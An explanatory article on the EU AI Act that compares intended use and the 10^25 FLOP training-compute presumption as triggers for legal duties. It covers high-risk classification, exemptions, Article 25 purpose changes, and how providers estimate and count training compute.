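# Training compute or intended use: two triggers for legal duties on AI in the EU AI Act

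## Two ways of deciding which AI the law covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few practices, puts strict duties on certain AI products and models, and adds little or nothing for the rest. To find out whether the strict duties apply to it, a company has to check two things. The first is the product's intended use. Software that sorts job applications, for example, generally comes under strict rules, however small and simple it is. The second is the amount of computation used to train a model. If training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), the law presumes that the model could do harm on a large scale, whatever its intended use.

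A trigger is a fact that brings a legal duty into force, as when a lorry's weight decides which licence its driver needs. A law on AI needs one because it covers such a wide range of systems. Under *Article 3* of the Artificial Intelligence Act, an AI system is, in short, a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That definition includes both spam filters and software that helps judges, and duties strict enough for the judge's software would be excessive for a spam filter. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, made this argument in a 2020 White Paper and added that the criteria for heavier duties had to be clear and easy for everyone concerned to apply. Even a trigger that tracks the danger perfectly is of little use if a company cannot check for itself, before it sells anything,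 whether the duties apply.

### Models, systems and the companies behind them

Intended use is a fact about an AI system, and training compute is a fact about an AI model. An AI model is the trained component, such as a large language model. An AI system is the product or service that people use, and it may contain one model or several. A model becomes a system only when someone adds the remaining parts, a user interface for instance. ChatGPT is a system, and inside it runs a model from OpenAI's GPT family. Microsoft runs its own system, Copilot, on GPT as well, as Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche point out in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025). (Their paper, which is critical of the compute trigger, comes from the think tank CERRE, with support or input from Amazon and Microsoft among others.)

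A general-purpose AI model, such as GPT, is one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many different systems. A model that only estimates whether borrowers will repay does not qualify.

Most of the Act's duties fall on providers. A provider is whoever develops a system or a model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, for money or for free. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. If a bank buys software to judge loan applications, the bank is the deployer and the software company is the provider. The provider also decides the system's intended purpose, which is the use it describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

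Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is one calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP here means the total number of operations, not the number per second. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need about 317 years to reach 10^25, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips.

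### Use came first

In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG), a panel that the Commission had set up, published guidelines for trustworthy AI. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page lists the seven requirements in them:

- human oversight, so that people can make informed decisions and step in
- security, accuracy and reliability, with a fallback for failures
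- respect for privacy, and sound management of data
- transparency, which includes telling people that they are dealing with an AI system
- fairness, meaning no unfair bias, and access for people with disabilities
- benefit to society and the environment, future generations included
- accountability, with audits and a way for people to seek redress

The guidelines were not binding and had no risk classes. The experts addressed all seven requirements to AI systems in general and advised developers to adapt them to the context of use. The Act took two things from the guidelines, the substance of many of its duties and the idea that how to apply them depends on context. The pyramid of risk levels that appears in most introductions to the Act came from elsewhere.

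The Act's duties for high-risk systems can be traced back through the White Paper to the experts' guidelines. More than 350 organisations tested the experts' checklist in the second half of 2019. They reported that existing law already reflected several of the requirements, but that in many sectors no law specifically covered transparency, traceability and human oversight. "Taking into account" the guidelines, the Commission listed possible duties on training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight, plus special rules for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). The first five have counterparts in Articles 10 to 15 of the Act. Non-discrimination had been reduced to a demand for representative training data, and environmental well-being has no article of its own among the duties for high-risk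 systems.

The White Paper added a trigger under which an application would count as high-risk if it passed two tests. It had to belong to a sector where significant risks are likely, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and the particular use had to be risky as well. A hospital's appointment scheduler belongs to healthcare, but a flaw in it will not normally do enough damage to justify a special law. The Commission would have treated AI used for recruitment or remote biometric identification as high-risk in any sector.

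This scheme had only two classes, high-risk and not high-risk. The German Data Ethics Commission had already called for five levels, ranging from no regulation for harmless systems to a ban on the most dangerous. The White Paper mentions the German plan, but mainly as a sign that member states might each adopt different rules.

When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it still based legal duties on how AI is used. *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing in the series *EU Legislation in Progress*, describes the proposal as focused on the specific use of AI systems and the associated risks. The two classes had become four tiers: banned practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties only (chatbots, for example), and everything else. Meyers and colleagues identify the underlying assumption that each system would have a particular purpose, so lawmakers could list the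 dangerous purposes in advance.

### Then came models without a purpose

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, during the negotiations on the AI Act. The same product could draft a contract, mark an essay or write computer code, without anyone having to choose its use in advance.

Days later, on 6 December, the Council of the EU, where the member governments negotiate, adopted its position on the Act, which still tied legal duties to a system's intended use. According to *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022), on the blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Council did not want to apply the high-risk rules directly to general-purpose systems. The Commission would first carry out an impact assessment and then specify in a follow-up rule how those rules should apply.

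Meyers and colleagues think the Act's original design, based on intended use, could have coped with ChatGPT. They reason that harm becomes concrete only when someone uses a system for something, so the system's provider could have stayed responsible no matter whose model was inside. But lawmakers had reasons to change the design. Companies that build systems were saying they could not answer for risks in a model someone else had made, while model makers replied that they could not answer for risks that arise only once somebody builds the model into a product. Lawmakers did not want each side to blame the other, or a model with dozens of uses to face dozens of possibly conflicting rules. There was also a perception that some risks come from the model itself, regardless of purpose.

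That last belief is the main justification for the compute trigger. If all the risk depended on how a model is used, lawmakers would have little reason to single it out for the size of its training run.

In 2023 the negotiators added a separate regime for general-purpose models, with stricter rules for those that pose systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a large-scale risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities and can spread through the products built on a model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The set of models that meet this standard may therefore change with the state of the art, as the European Commission acknowledges in its questions and answers.

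A company that has just finished training a model would struggle to apply either definition, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below this threshold.

Compute is thus a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. The law uses compute because it is easier to measure than risk. Intended use is also a proxy, as Meyers and colleagues say, although critics of the compute trigger sometimes write as if only compute were one. The provider's account of what a product is for stands in for what people will really do with it and how much harm that might cause.

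### What each trigger brings

| | High-risk systems (Articles 9 to 15) | All general-purpose models (Article 53) | General-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55, on top of Article 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings the duties in | The system's intended purpose, or the product it belongs to | The model's generality | High-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above 10^25 FLOP, or designation |
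| Who carries them | Provider of the system | Provider of the model | Provider of the model |
| Main duties | Manage risks over the system's life; govern the training data; write technical documentation; log events; give deployers instructions; allow for human oversight; achieve adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Keep technical documentation; inform companies that build on the model; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content | Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure |
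| Who supervises | National authorities, as a rule | The Commission's AI Office | The Commission's AI Office |

The duties in Article 53, which are largely paperwork, depend on whether a model is general-purpose, not on whether its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Compute still plays a small part in deciding this. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, training compute above 10^23 FLOP, together with the ability to generate language, images or video, is only a sign that a model is general-purpose.

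Of the heavier duties, those in Articles 9 to 15 concern how well a system does a known job. The provider of a credit-scoring system, for example, can count its errors on past loans and check whether they fall more often on one group of applicants than on another. Under Article 55 there is no known job to test against, so the provider has to work out what a model might do in anybody's hands. This requires searching for abilities that no customer has asked for and that the developers may not have known about.

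The 10^25 threshold also changes providers' duties after release. Meyers and colleagues note that providers of general-purpose models without systemic risk don't have to monitor their models on the market or report serious incidents. Providers of models above the threshold must do both, and those with open-source models also lose their exemption from writing documentation for the companies that build on their models.

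The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025 (European Commission, 2025), and the high-risk duties were due to start later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act further, in a package of changes that became the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026).

### Four cases

The table shows how the two triggers apply to four products. It assumes that the chat model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train and that its provider does not offer it for any use the Act lists as high-risk.

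| Case | Does its intended use trigger duties? | Does its training compute trigger duties? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small credit-scoring model in a bank's lending software | Yes | No | Articles 9 to 15, for the provider of the software |
| Frontier chat model with no listed use | No | Yes | Articles 53 and 55, for the provider of the model; the chatbot around it also has transparency duties |
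| The same model inside a hiring tool | Yes | Yes | Articles 9 to 15 for the provider of the tool; Articles 53 and 55 for the provider of the model |
| Spam filter | No | No | No extra duties before sale |

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring and CV sorting among its examples of high-risk uses. A credit-scoring model may need only an office computer to train, yet its output can lead a lender to refuse someone a mortgage. Any compute threshold low enough to cover that model would also cover a vast amount of harmless software. A chat model takes far more compute to train but has no particular purpose to put on a list, so a law based on intended use alone would not cover it until somebody built a product for a listed use.

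The hiring tool involves both sets of duties, but they usually fall on different companies. The tool's provider has to make sure that the rankings are accurate and that a recruiter can overrule them. The provider of the underlying model is responsible for checking whether the model could also help someone attack a computer network. Article 53 requires the model's provider to explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it, and Article 25 requires a written agreement on the information and technical help a supplier will give the provider of a high-risk system.

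Neither trigger applies to the spam filter. Its provider must still tell the authorities if it has reason to believe that the filter endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

A system can also move from one row to another when someone uses it for a new purpose. If a recruitment agency starts using a general chat assistant to rank CVs, the system's purpose changes but its training compute does not. Under Article 25, an organisation that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose takes over the duties of a provider, so the agency would have to comply with Articles 9 to 15. The original provider would have to help the agency with information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

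## How the AI Act classifies systems by intended use

Under Article 6, an AI system can qualify as high-risk either because it belongs to a product that already needs an outside safety inspection under EU law, or because its intended purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, such as choosing whom to hire. The provider applies this test itself before the system goes on sale, and national authorities can check the result later.

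Most of the detail on how to apply the test comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with final authority. The Commission missed its original deadline of February 2026, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026). It took comments until 23 July and, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy (2026), said it would adopt the final text by the end of the year. In early December, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) page still offered only the draft, so the Commission could still change any of its interpretations.

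### Products that need an outside inspection

Under the product route, in Article 6(1), a system is high-risk only if it meets two conditions. First, the system must itself be a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or its provider must intend it to be a safety component of such a product. These laws cover medical devices, toys and lifts, among many other products. Second, the product must go through a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks it against the legal requirements. The European Commission gives AI for robot-assisted surgery as one example.

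Classification by this route depends heavily on what counts as a safety component, which the European Parliament and Council clarified in 2026. A component counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that serves only convenience, performance or quality control does not count unless a fault in it would endanger health and safety. In a lift, a program that checks that the doors have closed before the lift moves would be a safety component, while one that predicts which floors will be busy, to shorten waits, normally would not. The provider's purpose is not the only test on this route, because a convenience feature that can injure someone when it breaks is a safety component however the provider describes it. The law firm Arthur Cox adds that only the AI Act's definition matters here, even where another product law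 defines the term differently.

The second condition is less settled. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *Artificial intelligence* (2026), called the Commission's draft reading expansive and expected it to bring in substantially more systems. In July lawmakers narrowed the condition to exclude products that need an outside inspection only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

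How Articles 9 to 15 apply to a high-risk product depends on which section of Annex I covers it. The articles do not apply directly to products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, so the EU has to write the requirements into each sector's own laws. Providers of Section A products use the inspection that the product already needs to show that they meet the AI requirements. The European Parliament and Council also told the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where product laws already protect people at least as well as the AI requirements do, so that providers do not have to do the same work twice.

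### A closed list of sensitive uses

Few of the systems that people argue about are lifts or surgical robots. Hiring software and credit scoring come in by the second route, Article 6(2), which refers to Annex III. The annex names eight areas and lists particular uses in each:

- biometrics, such as recognising emotions or identifying people at a distance
- critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity
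- education, such as deciding admissions or marking exams
- employment, such as recruitment, promotion, dismissal and monitoring of staff
- essential services, such as public benefits, credit scoring, life and health insurance, and emergency calls
- law enforcement, such as judging how reliable a piece of evidence is
- migration and border control, such as examining asylum claims
- justice and democratic processes, such as assisting judges or influencing how people vote

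A system used in one of these areas is high-risk by this route only if its particular use is on the list. The Commission must review the list every year and can add uses through a delegated act, a rule that amends part of a law under a power the law gives the Commission.

The high-risk areas often cover less than their names suggest. The European Commission treats a tool that ranks candidates for a recruiter as high-risk. A tool that ranks vacancies for a candidate may compare CVs and job descriptions in much the same way, but it is not on the list because only the candidate sees the result and the employer has no part in it. Credit scoring is listed only where the system assesses people. Software that scores companies from their balance sheets is not listed, even if it also checks an owner who is backing the company's loan. When an accounting firm uses AI to meet its legal duty to look for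 money laundering, the system does not count as law enforcement because the firm is not acting for the police.

None of these distinctions depends on how the software works. If two providers sold the same program, one to employers and the other to jobseekers, only the first provider's system would be high-risk.

### Four exemptions, and none for profiling

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a use listed in Annex III from the high-risk class if the provider can show that the system's task fits one of four descriptions. The exemptions do not apply to systems classified as high-risk through the product route. The table gives examples from the European Commission's draft.

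| Exemption | A task that qualifies | A task that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Writing a job description from a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications | Writing the description and choosing the qualifications as well |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Finding patterns in past decisions | Auditing anonymised hiring records for bias | Checking hiring decisions while evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics |
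| Preparing for an assessment | Giving a benefits official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending what to decide in a particular case |

A system has to fit only one of the four descriptions, and its provider does not also have to show that no risk remains. If the system fits none of them, the provider cannot claim an exception by arguing that it is harmless. The Commission wants all four read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. For example, sorting applications by the level of education applied for is procedural, but labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" involves a judgement.

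Article 6(3) exempts systems whose tasks do not materially influence the decision, but it keeps every system that profiles people within a listed use in the high-risk class, however small its task. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, finances, health or reliability. Grouping people by age or height need not be profiling, but using such data to predict who will do a job well is. The exemption does not cover profiling because evaluating a person is hard to describe as a clerical step.

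The rule is stricter than that explanation requires. In the draft's example about recruiters, the software evaluates the interviewers rather than the applicants. It might otherwise have been exempt as a check on past patterns, but it loses the exemption because the rule applies to profiling of any person.

Providers decide for themselves whether they are exempt, but before a system goes on sale they must record its intended purpose, why the use is on the list, which exemption applies and why the system does not profile anyone. They must also enter the system in a public EU database. An authority that disagrees with the exemption can order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid them.

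### What counts as the intended purpose

Classification under Annex III depends on a system's intended purpose, as the provider describes it in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. Under Article 3, the intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use. The provider's private intentions do not count, and neither do sales, because the provider has to classify the system before it has any customers.

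The Act uses the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for uses that fall outside a system's intended purpose but that a provider could have predicted. A provider of a high-risk system must take such misuse into account when it manages risks. But the misuse cannot by itself make a system high-risk, because classification depends on the intended purpose.

Classifying a system by its intended use works well for a product with one purpose, but a chatbot can have hundreds of uses, and its provider may have written nothing about most of them. Under the European Commission's draft, if a provider presents its system as useful for nearly everything and does not consistently exclude the listed uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially where the system is capable of them and people can be expected to try them. The relevant documents include contracts, terms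 of service, usage policies, adverts and manuals.

A provider that forbids high-risk uses in its terms of service still has a high-risk system if its examples or product positioning promote those uses. A restriction only counts if it is clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's material. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and thinks it may set a high bar. Many providers of general-purpose AI recommend their products for human resources, legal research or public-sector decisions, all of which overlap with the high-risk uses listed in Annex III.

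The Commission's reading arguably stretches the definition. Article 3 ties a system's intended purpose to what the provider has specified, and a provider that has never mentioned recruitment could argue that it has not specified that use. But if silence were enough, a company could reduce its duties by making its sales materials vaguer. The disagreement matters a great deal for general chatbots, and a court will probably have to settle it.

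### Human reviewers and linked systems

A provider cannot take its system out of the high-risk class by putting a person in charge of the final decision. The European Commission's reason is that a reviewer does not change what the system is for. Article 14 also requires human oversight for high-risk systems, so it would be odd if providing that oversight removed the requirement.

One of the draft's examples is a tool that compares CVs with a job description and gives recruiters a "top 5". Although recruiters can override it, the tool is high-risk because they use its rankings as a main input and it could push women or disabled candidates down the list. Human involvement matters only as evidence for one of the four exemptions, where it can help show that the software's own task is procedural or preparatory.

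Under the draft, a provider also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by splitting its software into modules. If a ranking tool has one module that extracts skills from CVs, another that compares them with the vacancy and a third that sorts the results, the first might qualify as a narrow procedural task on its own. But the provider has to classify the modules as a single system if together they materially influence a decision about a person. The same applies to agentic systems, in which AI agents carry out a series of linked actions with some independence. If those actions together serve a listed use, the whole system is high-risk, and the provider cannot claim an exemption for any part of it. A module is excluded from the high-risk system only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence how anyone examines an individual case.

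### When somebody else changes the purpose

Even a provider that describes its product carefully can lose control of what happens to it, so Article 25 makes another company the provider in three situations. The first is when a company puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market. The second is when it substantially modifies such a system and the system remains high-risk. The third is when it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk, as the recruitment agency did when it used a chat assistant to rank CVs. Article 25 explicitly includes general-purpose systems in this third situation.

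The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it has to help its successor. Before 2026 the Act described this help only in general terms. The European Parliament and Council kept those words and added a list of what the help must include where relevant:

- technical documentation that is good enough to assess whether the system complies
- information about known limitations and ways in which the system fails
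- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The Act still has an opt-out for providers that clearly rule out high-risk uses. If a chatbot company drafts this exclusion well and its marketing doesn't contradict it, the chatbot stays out of the high-risk class and the company doesn't have to help customers who ignore the exclusion.

### The new dates

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III uses were due to begin. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The duties for AI in products covered by Annex I start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

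One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. A provider that follows the EU's official standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. Without them, it has to work out for itself what, for example, adequate accuracy means. According to Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

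From 2 December 2027, some deployers of Annex III systems will have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. The Commission is collecting comments on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The postponement also exempts more existing systems. According to *Employment Spotlight*, from the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, Annex III systems already in use before 2 December 2027 escape the duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An employer that installs ranking software in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without the provider ever having to meet Articles 9 to 15. That seems less likely for tools built on chatbots, because their developers often replace the underlying models.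 However, how big a change counts as significant is open to argument.

### One chatbot, three situations

Suppose a company sells a general chatbot by subscription, and offices use it to draft emails, summarise reports and write code. The chatbot is not part of an inspected product, so it can be high-risk only under Annex III, which depends on how the company describes it. If the website shows a personnel department using it to compare candidates, recruitment is part of the intended purpose, whatever the terms of service say. If the company never mentions recruitment but advertises the chatbot for every kind of office work, the result is the same under the Commission's draft. To stay out of the high-risk class, the company has to exclude the listed uses explicitly and keep its adverts, manuals and contracts consistent with that exclusion. It then has no duties under Articles 9 to 15, but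 it still has to make sure that people know they are talking to a machine.

Next the company launches a recruitment edition, which reads applications and gives the recruiter a ranked list. It uses the same model, but this edition is high-risk because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. No exemption is available, even though the recruiter can reorder the ranking, because the software evaluates and profiles every applicant it ranks. From 2 December 2027 the company must comply with Articles 9 to 15 for this edition. The general edition should keep its own classification unless the company starts selling it for hiring too.

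If a separate software firm had built the recruitment edition instead, with the chatbot company's approval, that firm would be the provider. The chatbot company would have to supply documentation, a description of known failures and access for testing.

In the last situation, an employer subscribes to the general edition, whose terms forbid its use in hiring. The personnel office pastes in applications anyway and asks the chatbot to rank them. This gives the chatbot a listed purpose, so under Article 25 the employer goes from being a deployer to being the provider of a high-risk system, with the full set of duties. The employer could hardly meet them, because it would have to answer for training data it has never seen, and the chatbot company does not have to help, having clearly ruled out such uses. In practice the employer would have to stop or buy a product made for ranking applicants.

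That result assumes the chatbot company actually excluded hiring. If its adverts contradict its terms, then on the Commission's reading the chatbot was high-risk from the start. The rule about changing the purpose would not apply, because it covers only systems that were not already high-risk. The chatbot company would be the provider, probably in breach of its duties, and the employer would remain a deployer.

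It is also unclear how much an employer has to do to change the chatbot's purpose. Article 3 defines the purpose by the provider's documents, which the employer has not altered. A written hiring procedure built around the chatbot looks like a new purpose, but it is less clear whether one manager pasting in three CVs on one occasion would count. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which are meant to explain in more detail when each of its three situations arises.

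## How the 10^25 FLOP presumption works

A company can largely decide, through the wording of its website and terms of service, whether its chatbot counts as high-risk. It has much less control over its model's training compute, which doesn't depend on that wording. However, the provider calculates the compute itself, and usually has to do so before the model exists.

### The legal test and the presumption

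Under Article 51(1)(a), a general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is only presumed to have them, under Article 51(2).

A model below the threshold therefore still belongs in the class if it has high-impact capabilities, even though no presumption applies. Its provider, however, has little to measure it against. Article 51 calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks, and leaves the Commission to specify them in delegated acts. No such acts existed when the Commission explained its reading of these articles in July 2025, so in practice classification depended almost entirely on compute.

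The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply most of the detail on how to count training compute. The guidelines do not bind providers or the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### Notice within two weeks

Under Article 52(1), the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". Providers will usually know in advance, because they have to reserve thousands of chips before a large training run and so know roughly how much computation they will use. The Commission therefore expects an estimate before the start of pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks start when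 the provider makes it.

If a model's estimated training compute is below the threshold, the provider has to keep tracking the total, even after release. The Commission treats a model and the later versions that the same provider develops from it as one model. A model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train could therefore cross the threshold a year later through further training.

In the notice, providers must give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how they arrived at it. They send the notice through EU SEND, a secure platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page.

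A notice this early gives the regulator time to prepare but little information about danger. Article 52 requires only this one notice. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an expert report for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommended three: when the company commits the chips, after training, and when the model is final.

### What a rebuttal has to show

Article 52(2) lets the provider argue, when it submits its notice, that the model "exceptionally" does not pose systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The European Commission accepts that a provider can do this by showing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, since the Act defines systemic risk as specific to those capabilities.

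The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It has to supply what it knows about the model's capabilities, including benchmark results. If training has not finished, these results can be forecasts, for example from smaller training runs. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, size, training data and methods, and the tools it is expected to use.

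The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of the notice, so a rebuttal that would fail this year might succeed in two years for a model with the same abilities. The Commission also considers how far the model is above the threshold. On these criteria, the best candidate for rebuttal would probably be a model only slightly over 10^25 FLOP whose test results are well behind those of the leading models.

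A provider can also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk. This looks much harder, and the guidelines give no example of an argument that would work. The Commission will not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason. A company that has trained its model to refuse requests for help with weapons can count this towards its duty to reduce risk under Article 55, but it still has that duty. Similarly, in the Commission's view, having human reviewers does not remove the high-risk classification that calls for them.

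Before rejecting a rebuttal, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and let it see the file and respond. Under Article 52(3), the Commission rejects arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated, and the model stays classified as having systemic risk. The provider must comply with Article 55 while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. It can reverse that decision if the facts change or prove wrong, and it can still designate the model later.

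The Commission has been able to decide rebuttals since 2 August 2025. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of it accepting or rejecting one. This is weak evidence that no provider has tried, because the Commission has to protect providers' confidential information. Without public decisions, though, outsiders can't tell how strictly the Commission applies "manifestly" in practice.

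### Counting chips and hours

There are two common ways to estimate training compute. One uses the hardware:

C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of each chip × share of peak speed achieved

C is the training compute in FLOP, and the peak speed is in operations per second. The last factor is needed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for another calculation to finish. Erben and colleagues report that this factor is usually 20% to 60% for language models.

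One of the Commission's examples is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. The Commission assumes a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, of which the chips achieved half. Training therefore used 200,000 chip-hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 3 × 10^14 operations per second × 0.5, or roughly 10^23 FLOP.

Frontier developers use far more hardware. Meta trained its language model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of nearly 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, the cluster would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 18 days.

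A chip's peak speed, in operations per second, is typically twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit numbers. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision, so switching to 8-bit numbers can shorten training but doesn't reduce a developer's total.

### Counting parameters and words

The other method needs no information about hardware. For most large language models, a good approximation is

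C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting repeats.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter when the model trains on one token. In the forward pass, where the model makes a prediction, it multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, or 2N in all.

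The backward pass works out how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. It involves two calculations, each about the same size as the forward pass. One carries the error back to the previous layer, using one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The other finds the correction for each parameter by multiplying the error by the incoming value and adding the result to a total for the batch of training text. The backward pass therefore takes 4N operations per token, and the two passes together take 6N, or 6ND over D tokens.

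A layer that computes y = Wx in the forward pass needs two more products in the backward pass: the transpose of W times the error in y, and the error in y times the transpose of x. Each of the three products takes about two operations for every entry in W. If a developer freezes some parameters, meaning training doesn't change them, it can skip the last product for them, and the factor of 6 falls to 4 for those parameters.

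The table applies the formula to two of the Commission's unnamed examples and to Llama 3.1 405B.

| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission example with 3.8 billion parameters | 3.8 × 10^9 | 3.3 × 10^12 | 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Commission example with 600 million parameters | 6 × 10^8 | 3.6 × 10^13 | 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.05 × 10^11 | 1.56 × 10^13 | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

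The 600-million-parameter model used more training compute than the 3.8-billion-parameter one because its developer trained it on about eleven times as much text. Llama used about 500 times as much compute as the 3.8-billion-parameter model, which is nearly four times the threshold.

The formula leaves out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each token to the others in the same text. The omitted part grows with the length of the text, but most of Llama's training texts were about 8,000 tokens long, and only about 5% of the training involved texts of 131,000 tokens. A detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues that includes this part gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so the simple formula's result is only about 6% too low.

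A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the parameter count N should include only those. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, N is 40 billion.

Across 23 models whose developers had published enough information, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues therefore wanted providers to report both estimates and use the geometric mean (the square root of their product). The Commission lets providers choose any method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. An error of that size would not move Llama to the other side of the threshold. But a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

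### What goes into the total

Neither formula specifies which computation to include. Besides the main training run, developers generate synthetic training data, fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, and run many unsuccessful experiments. Under Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the total includes computation used for activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. From this, the European Commission derives a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

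| Count | Leave out |
|---|---|
| Everything that directly updates the model's parameters | Tests of the finished model, including attempts to make it misbehave |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training the separate models whose parameters the developer combines into the final one | Training a larger "parent" model from which the new model learns |
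| | Training helper models, such as reward models that score answers |
| | Experiments that help only because the staff learn from them |

A developer that generates 100 synthetic samples and keeps the best ten has to count the computation for all 100, because it could not have picked the ten without the rest. Erben and colleagues had recommended leaving out synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models. They compared it to text written by people, which also uses none of the developer's training compute. But they acknowledged that the recital lists synthetic data generation. The Commission followed the recital but made an exception for public data, which is practical because a developer that collects text from the internet often can't tell which of it a machine wrote.

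Merging models can produce one that exceeds the threshold even if none of the originals comes near it. Suppose a developer trains ten models separately with 2 × 10^24 FLOP each and combines their parameters. On a straightforward reading of the guidelines, the result counts as 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues considered a similar case, in which a developer assembles ten models into a mixture-of-experts model, and preferred to count only the largest of the ten. They doubted that assembling models creates abilities in proportion to the compute. They also noted that a developer could then hide compute by spreading it over many models.

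The guidelines do not mention reinforcement learning by name, although it has become an important part of training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the scores its attempts receive. The general rule clearly covers the compute used for the adjustments. It should also cover the compute used for the attempts, since the model could not improve without them and they resemble synthetic data that the developer does not release.

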